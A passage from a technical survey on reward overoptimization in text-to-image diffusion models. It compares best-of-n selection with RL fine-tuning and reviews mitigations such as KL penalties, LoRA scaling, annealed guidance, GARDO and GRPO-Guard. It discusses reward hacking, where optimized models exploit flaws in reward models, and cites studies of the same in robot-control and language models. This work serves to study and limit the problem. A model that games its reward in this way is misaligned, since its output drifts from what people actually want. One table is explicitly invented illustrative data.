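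The vision-language judge passed too many of the wrong images selected by best-of-16. The picker had preferred each selected image to 15 others, so the wrong ones tended to have mistakes that a vision-language model misses. Of the selected images, 29.6% were wrong, and the judge passed 34.7% of those, which added 10.3 points to the measured accuracy of best-of-16. Passing wrong images added only 4.5 points for the trained model. The 5.8-point difference is enough to hide the gap that people saw.

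The errors were in the same directions in the second human check. Across the many statistical tests in the study, the evidence is stronger for the vision-language judge's error than for the detector's. Either way, the conclusion of a comparison between selection and training can depend on the judge, even when the judge is a different model from both the reward and the picker.

### Converting the result to KL divergence

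Best-of-n has a KL divergence of at most 1.15 nats at n = 7.5 and at most 1.84 nats at n = 16. The perfect picker's divergence is lower because it scores each image only as pass or fail. For example, on a prompt where 41.2% of base images pass, best-of-8 has a divergence of 0.81 nats, while the upper bound is 1.20.

These figures describe the selected base images, not how far the trained model moved. Increasing accuracy from 41.2% to 68.0% requires an average image-level KL of only about 0.15 nats, but the trained model may have moved much further by changing features the judges ignore.

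Training appears to have changed the composition of the images and reduced their variety. Objects filled 17% of the picture in the trained model's images, compared with 30% in the base model's. For 32 images of one prompt, a diversity measure that estimates the number of clearly different pictures gave 3.1 for the trained model and 4.9 for the base model at the prompt-guidance strength used in training. Best-of-n used stronger guidance, chosen to suit selection, so the two methods also started from different distributions.

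Bhatnagar also tested whether the trained model behaved like a tilted distribution. With a pass/fail reward, tilting multiplies the odds of a correct image by $e^{1/\alpha}$ for every prompt. The odds rose by a factor of about six on average, but the factor varied far more between prompts than chance would explain and was larger on prompts where the base model was weak. Applying the same factor to every prompt would have given an accuracy of 61.5%, but the trained model reached 68.0%. No single α describes the result well, though some deviation is expected because the training reward was not strictly pass/fail.

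### Giving both models more samples

Selection can also improve a trained model's images. In *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, Wang and Ying (2026) tested the base and trained versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at the same values of n, up to 128, on 800 prompts from GenEval2, a harder successor to GenEval. They used a vision-language model to score how well each image met the separate requirements of its prompt, and selected the best image by the same score.

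| n | Base model | Flow-GRPO | QUPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.235 | 0.229 |
| 8 | 0.419 | 0.441 | 0.462 |
| 32 | 0.568 | 0.566 | 0.596 |
| 128 | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.700 |

The base model caught up with Flow-GRPO at about n = 32 and was ahead at n = 128. The explanation uses the factor $n u^{n-1}$ from the best-of-n formula. Let $\Delta Q(u)$ be the difference between the trained and base models' scores at quantile $u$, averaged over prompts. The trained model's advantage under best-of-n is then

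$$\int_0^1 \Delta Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

Best-of-n selection weights all score quantiles equally at n = 1, but at n = 128 it puts 98% of the weight on the top 3% of images. Training had improved typical images but lowered the scores of the best ones, so it helped at small n and hurt at large n.

QUPO, the team's own method, changes the training objective to a weighted sum of the expected best-of-k rewards for k from 1 to 16. This gives more weight to rare, excellent images. The trained model continued to outperform the base model through n = 128.

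For models trained to render text, the advantage over the base model shrank as n grew but remained positive. For models trained on PickScore, the advantage stayed almost constant when HPSv2 both selected and scored the images, though HPSv2 may share some of PickScore's errors.

In Bhatnagar's experiment, the base model did not overtake the trained one when both generated the same number of images and a perfect selector chose among them. The trained model's lead fell from 26.8 points with one image to 11.8 with 32. The two studies used different prompts and scoring rules, which may explain why their results disagree. Wang and Ying repeated their test with one vision-language model selecting images and another scoring them, and the base model again overtook Flow-GRPO. But no people checked the selected images, and Bhatnagar's results suggest that two vision-language models can overlook the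 same mistakes.

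## Limiting overoptimization in search and in training

No value of n, number of training steps or KL budget is safe for every generator and reward, so a team has to measure the limit for its own setup. It can then try penalties and other controls that allow more optimization before the images get worse.

### Choosing a stopping point

Following the procedure under "Measuring overoptimization in generated images", the team tests its method at several settings, from weak to strong. At each one it records the optimized reward, at least two held-out rewards, and how often people prefer the result to the base model's image. It then plots the held-out rewards and the human preference against the optimized reward, rather than n or training steps, so that search and training fit on the same plot. The team sets the limit at the last setting before a held-out reward or human preference levels off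 or falls while the optimized reward keeps rising.

The numbers below are invented. They assume 400 prompts with one human judgment each, and show one held-out reward for brevity.

| Setting | Optimized reward | Held-out reward | Preferred to the base image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.40 | 0.90 | 50% |
| Best-of-4 | 5.81 | 0.95 | 57% |
| Best-of-16 | 6.11 | 0.98 | 61% |
| Best-of-64 | 6.34 | 0.96 | 60% |
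| Best-of-256 | 6.53 | 0.90 | 53% |
| Checkpoint 100 | 5.85 | 0.96 | 58% |
| Checkpoint 200 | 6.20 | 0.99 | 62% |
| Checkpoint 300 | 6.55 | 0.91 | 52% |
| Checkpoint 400 | 6.85 | 0.66 | 38% |

The team limits search to n = 16. Each percentage has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so people may like best-of-64 as much as best-of-16, but best-of-64 requires four times as many samples, and the held-out reward has started to fall at that point. In training, the curves diverge somewhere between checkpoints 200 and 300, so the team keeps checkpoint 200. It should then confirm both choices on new prompts.

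A limit on n is easy to reuse, since n = 16 always keeps the KL divergence at or below 1.84 nats. A checkpoint number doesn't carry over to a run with a different learning rate, so the team should also record the optimized reward and the path KL at that checkpoint. Repeating the analysis for each kind of prompt is worthwhile, because accuracy can peak earlier for some kinds than for others, as it did in Bhatnagar's experiment.

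In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a training run in which the training reward and held-out rewards diverged. They trained only on CLIP's measure of agreement with the prompt and tracked three other rewards: HPS, HP (another human preference score) and ICT, which they had developed earlier.

| Change from the base model | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
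|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (optimized) | +0.03% | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | 0.00% | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | 0.00% | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | 0.00% | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

The limit here is about step 200. Someone who had checked only ICT would have seen no reason to stop at all.

### Why training needs a limit

Early stopping selects a checkpoint from a training run without changing how the model trains. It requires no extra training, but *GRPO-Guard* warns that it may leave the model under-optimized. Other controls change the training itself to try to reach a higher reward before reward and actual image quality diverge.

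*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) proves that reward hacking is inevitable without any control. The average reward can reach the maximum only if every image has the maximum reward, so a model that maximizes only the average must always produce the top-scoring image for a prompt, or one of several if they tie. The proof assumes that the model can represent any distribution, that training reaches the optimum without a penalty, and that the reward has a sharp peak rather than a plateau of equally good images. A model trained with LoRA can't represent every distribution, but Jena and colleagues saw a severe loss of diversity there too.

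They conclude that flaws in the reward are not the cause of reward hacking. This is true of the loss of diversity, which would happen even if the reward matched human taste perfectly, but not of artifacts, because under a perfect reward the one remaining image would be the best one. Their argument does explain why diversity still collapsed when Clark and colleagues randomly switched off more than 95% of the reward network during training. Averaged over the random choices, such a reward is another fixed reward with its own peak.

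### KL penalties and LoRA scaling

Jena and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 and SDXL with DRaFT, using eight KL penalty weights from 0.1 to 50. SDXL produced good images at a weight of 10, but v1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1. Each weight needs its own training run of 32 GPU-hours, so trying all eight for one model and one reward takes 256 GPU-hours. The penalty was a sum of squared differences between noise predictions, so it is not measured in nats. A stronger penalty should keep a model closer to its base, so the breakdown of v1.4 probably reflects unstable training rather than a general weakness of KL penalties.

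LoRA scaling avoids repeated training. After a single run, the user multiplies the LoRA weights by a factor between 0 (the base model) and 1 (the trained model). Jena and colleagues show that if the training loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum, a factor of 1/(1+c) gives the same result as adding a penalty to the loss equal to c times a squared distance from the base weights. Halving the LoRA weights corresponds to c = 1. If the network's predictions changed in proportion to the LoRA weights, halving them would also cut the path KL to about a quarter, but real networks are not that linear.

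LoRA scaling tended to preserve more diversity than the KL penalty at a given PickScore, while the KL penalty tended to preserve more at a given HPSv2 score. Both methods pull every denoising step toward the base model. Jena and colleagues think this is a mistake because early steps determine the composition and late steps add detail. Diversity therefore needs protection mostly in the early steps, and pulling the late steps toward a base model whose images people like less just lowers the reward.

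### Using the tuned model only late in sampling

Their alternative, annealed importance guidance (AIG), blends the predictions of the two models:

$$\hat\epsilon(x_t) = \gamma(t)\,\epsilon_{\text{base}}(x_t) + (1-\gamma(t))\,\epsilon_{\text{tuned}}(x_t),$$

where γ falls from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the finished image. With a stochastic sampler, blending multiplies the KL cost of a step from a given $x_t$ by $(1-\gamma)^2$. A step with γ = 0.8 costs only 4% as much as an unblended one, while the last steps cost as much as before.

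AIG gave a better trade-off between reward and diversity than KL penalties or LoRA scaling, though its advantage was smaller for HPSv2 than for PickScore. In a study that collected more than 1,500 votes from 36 participants, people found AIG's images more varied and of higher quality than DRaFT's. The study compared AIG only with unregularized DRaFT, so it does not show whether people prefer AIG to a well-chosen penalty.

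*ImageReFL* (Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues, 2025) uses the base model for the first steps and the tuned model for the rest. A model tuned in the usual way needs many of the steps to improve an image, so ImageReFL also trains the model to make its improvements late. It adds noise to real photographs and trains the model to turn the noisy versions into higher-scoring images. An ordinary denoising loss and occasional full runs from pure noise keep the model from overfitting.

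The table gives their results for SDXL trained on HPSv2.1, with 40 sampling steps. Diversity is the average distance between images generated from the same prompt, measured with the vision network DINO.

| Method | Steps with the tuned model | HPSv2.1 (optimized) | ImageReward | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 40 | 39.31 | 1.475 | 22.96 | 0.153 |
| ReFL with AIG | Blended | 37.48 | 1.295 | 23.00 | 0.233 |
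| ReFL with a switch | 20 | 37.02 | 1.445 | 23.25 | 0.232 |
| ImageReFL | 5 | 37.00 | 1.519 | 23.54 | 0.212 |

The last three rows have nearly the same optimized reward, so they can be compared directly. The simple switch kept as much diversity as AIG and had better held-out rewards. ImageReFL had the best held-out rewards but slightly less diversity. Participants in a 20-person study judged ImageReFL more diverse than ReFL in 69% to 77% of comparisons, depending on the model and reward. They also usually found it more attractive in three of the four setups. In the fourth, Stable Diffusion v1.5 trained on HPSv2.1, they found it more attractive in 46% of comparisons.

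A late switch works only when the reward mostly concerns style. Jena and colleagues acknowledge that AIG relies on there being a high-scoring image close to each composition the base model starts, which may not be true when the reward concerns counts or positions. Bhatnagar's results support this, since most of the improvement in accuracy came from the first few steps, so a late switch would lose most of the benefit for such a reward. Sorokin and colleagues also note that users have to keep two sets of weights, although this takes little extra storage when the tuned weights are a LoRA.

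### Penalizing only suspicious images

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, have a different objection to uniform KL penalties. If two images have the same reward but one is a thousand times less likely under the base model, it is also a thousand times less likely under the tilted distribution. The penalty therefore discourages good images just because the base model rarely produces them. It also slows learning by pulling the model back toward a suboptimal base.

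GARDO applies the penalty only to the roughly 10% of images whose reward looks least trustworthy. To find them, it calculates the share of the batch that each image outscores on the optimized reward, then subtracts the average share it outscores on two other rewards, the aesthetic score and ImageReward. For example, if the optimized reward is text accuracy and an image outscores 95% of the batch on it but only 30% and 20% on the other two, the difference is 0.70.

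GARDO makes two further changes to encourage exploration. It replaces the reference model with the current model whenever the divergence between them passes a threshold, or after a set number of updates. It also multiplies the advantage of each above-average image by its distance from the most similar image in its group, so good images that look different count for more. Below-average images don't get this bonus, so the model isn't rewarded for images that are unusual but bad.

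He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps on GenEval, with these results:

| Training | GenEval (optimized) | HPSv3 (held out) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Uniform KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity bonus | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

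At the same GenEval score, GARDO avoided most of the damage from unpenalized training, though its HPSv3 score was still below the base model's. Improvements in ImageReward and the aesthetic score would be weaker evidence, because GARDO uses both during training. The uniform penalty gave the best HPSv3 score but a much lower GenEval score after the same number of steps. This is evidence that the penalty slows learning, but not that it prevents it, because Flow-GRPO's penalized model caught up after longer training.

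He and colleagues also trained models to draw one to nine objects and then asked them to draw ten. The base model succeeded 1% of the time, a model trained with a strong penalty 9%, one with a penalty a quarter as strong 27%, one without a penalty 28%, and GARDO 38%. The weaker penalty therefore hardly reduced the ability to draw more objects than in training.

Replacing the reference model removes any fixed limit on the total divergence, because the reward's effect can accumulate with each replacement, as in DAV.

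### Repairing the clipping

Like DDPO, Flow-GRPO clips the ratio of new to old step probabilities. In *GRPO-Guard*, the researchers found that this works poorly for updates that make an above-average image more likely. If an update moves the mean of a step by Δμ and the sampler's noise has standard deviation $s_t$, the logarithm of the ratio averages

$$-\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2s_t^2},$$

which is minus the KL divergence between the old and new steps. As the model moves, the ratios therefore drift downward and rarely reach the upper limit. In the Flow-GRPO runs, *GRPO-Guard* reports no clipping at the upper limit at any step.

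The remedy adds the missing term back to the log ratio and multiplies the result by $s_t$, so one clipping range suits every step. A second correction balances update sizes across noise levels. When the two methods reached a comparable optimized reward, a composite score from HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward stayed stable with GRPO-Guard but declined with Flow-GRPO. People who compared 100 pairs of images per task also preferred GRPO-Guard's image quality. GRPO-Guard used a lower learning rate, which may account for some of the difference. Its clipping limits only single updates, so small updates can still add up to a large divergence.

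### Rewarding diversity and setting a target for each prompt

Liu, Li and colleagues (*Beyond the Dirac Delta*, 2026) also trace the loss of diversity to training on the current model's images. Even a KL penalty can't restore a composition that the model no longer generates.

DRIFT makes three changes to training. It generates twice as many images as it needs and learns from a group of similar ones, leaving out those with extreme rewards. It adds noise to the numerical representation of the prompt, mostly in the early denoising steps. It also gives each image a bonus for differing from the others in its group. The paper includes a proof that this bonus leaves the best possible model unchanged, but the usual proof of this kind holds only if the bonus adds up to the same total for every finished image. In DRIFT, the total depends on how much the finished image differs from the others in its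 group, so the bonus can change which model is best, and that may be why it helps.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore, DRIFT scored 0.47 on one measure of diversity, compared with 0.44 for GARDO, 0.40 for a uniform KL penalty and 0.65 for the base model. Recall is the share of the base model's variety that the tuned model still covers, and it showed the largest reported gain, 81% at matched reward. DRIFT's recall was still only 0.17, and the other trained models had recall between 0.07 and 0.14, so all of them had lost most of that variety.

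Ba and colleagues attribute overoptimization to giving every prompt the same target, although some prompts allow much higher rewards than others. But in the usual loss, as they write it, the reward is subtracted from a constant target. The constant doesn't affect the gradient, so its value can't cause overoptimization. Their method still makes an important change by giving training a point at which to stop increasing the reward.

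Before training, the base model makes 50 images for each prompt, and four rewards score them. The method keeps the Pareto frontier, the images that no other image beats on all the rewards together. Optimal transport, which matches two sets of points at the lowest total distance, then assigns weaker images to points on the frontier. The loss is based on squared distance, so training pushes an image less as it approaches its target. At intervals, GPT-4o checks for early signs of collapse. If it finds any, training drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. A final stage uses only the more reliable rewards and lets the frontier move to higher scores.

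The team counted how many images beat the base model's on all four rewards, which an average can't show. The method's share was 17.1%, compared with 13.7% for the best alternative, and 2.4% of its images were worse on all four. With fixed targets, adding the GPT-4o check had reduced the share of images worse on all four from 7.2% to 4.3%. Ten annotators preferred the method's images to the base model's 76% of the time, and to those from training on HP alone 61% of the time.

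Teams can also change the reward, for example by adding ArtifactReward. Ban and colleagues turned their detectors for garbled text and style drift into training penalties. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) treats reward hacking as an adversarial attack and takes gradients from a reward made more robust to such attacks. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a cause of reward hacking outside the reward, in which samplers can leave noise in the image that a reward model scores as if it were texture.

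### Limits for search

The simplest way to limit overoptimization in best-of-n is to use a smaller n. If a defect occurs in one in 1,000 images from the base model and the user will accept it in at most 2% of results, n = 20 stays within that limit under any reward.

Changing the picker can help more, because with a better picker a large n improves results, as it did with the vision-language picker in Bhatnagar's test. Another option is a pessimistic picker, which lowers the scores of unusual candidates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on grade-school math problems kept rising with n under such a picker, but rose and then fell under ordinary best-of-n.

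Soft selection, or soft best-of-n, leaves the reward and n unchanged but favors the top score less strongly as α grows. For Gaussian scores with standard deviation σ, setting α = σ limits the KL divergence to 0.5 nats for any n. Some papers, including *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), use β for 1/α, so a larger β favors the top score more strongly.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves how quickly the result approaches the tilted distribution. For rewards between 0 and 1,

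$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\alpha \,\|\, q_{n,\alpha}) \le \frac{1}{n}\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{2\alpha}\right),$$

where $q_{n,\alpha}$ is the distribution of selected outputs. With 64 candidates, the bound is about 0.1 nats at α = 0.3 but 86 nats at α = 0.1, where it is useless. Even a close match is no protection against a bad reward, since the tilted distribution can overoptimize too.

Soft selection has had modest results in tests. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried it on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions and four levels of softness. No single level was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of error in the scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents HedgeTune, a procedure for choosing n or the softness. HedgeTune did much better than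 ordinary best-of-n on language models.

### Which limits come with a guarantee

| Control | Guarantee | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on n | KL of at most log n − (n−1)/n, and no image more than n times as likely | Independent draws from the base model |
| Soft selection | KL no higher than the tilted distribution's, and no image more than n times as likely | Independent draws from the base model |
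| Particle sampling with K particles and m selections | Path KL of at most m log K | Particles move only by the base model's steps |
| KL penalty | Path KL of at most the gain in reward divided by α | The penalty covers the whole path, and training improved the penalized objective |

These guarantees limit how far the output moves but don't ensure that people will like it. For a KL penalty, the limit can be hundreds of nats, which is too loose to be useful. Only test results support early stopping, LoRA scaling, AIG, ImageReFL, GARDO, GRPO-Guard, DRIFT, Pareto-guided optimal transport, tempering in DAS and the noise penalty in DNO.

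When a user selects among images from a fine-tuned model, the guarantees for selection are relative to that model, not the original base model. If training has already raised the rate of a defect from 0.1% to 5% of images, best-of-4 selection can raise it to 18.5%.
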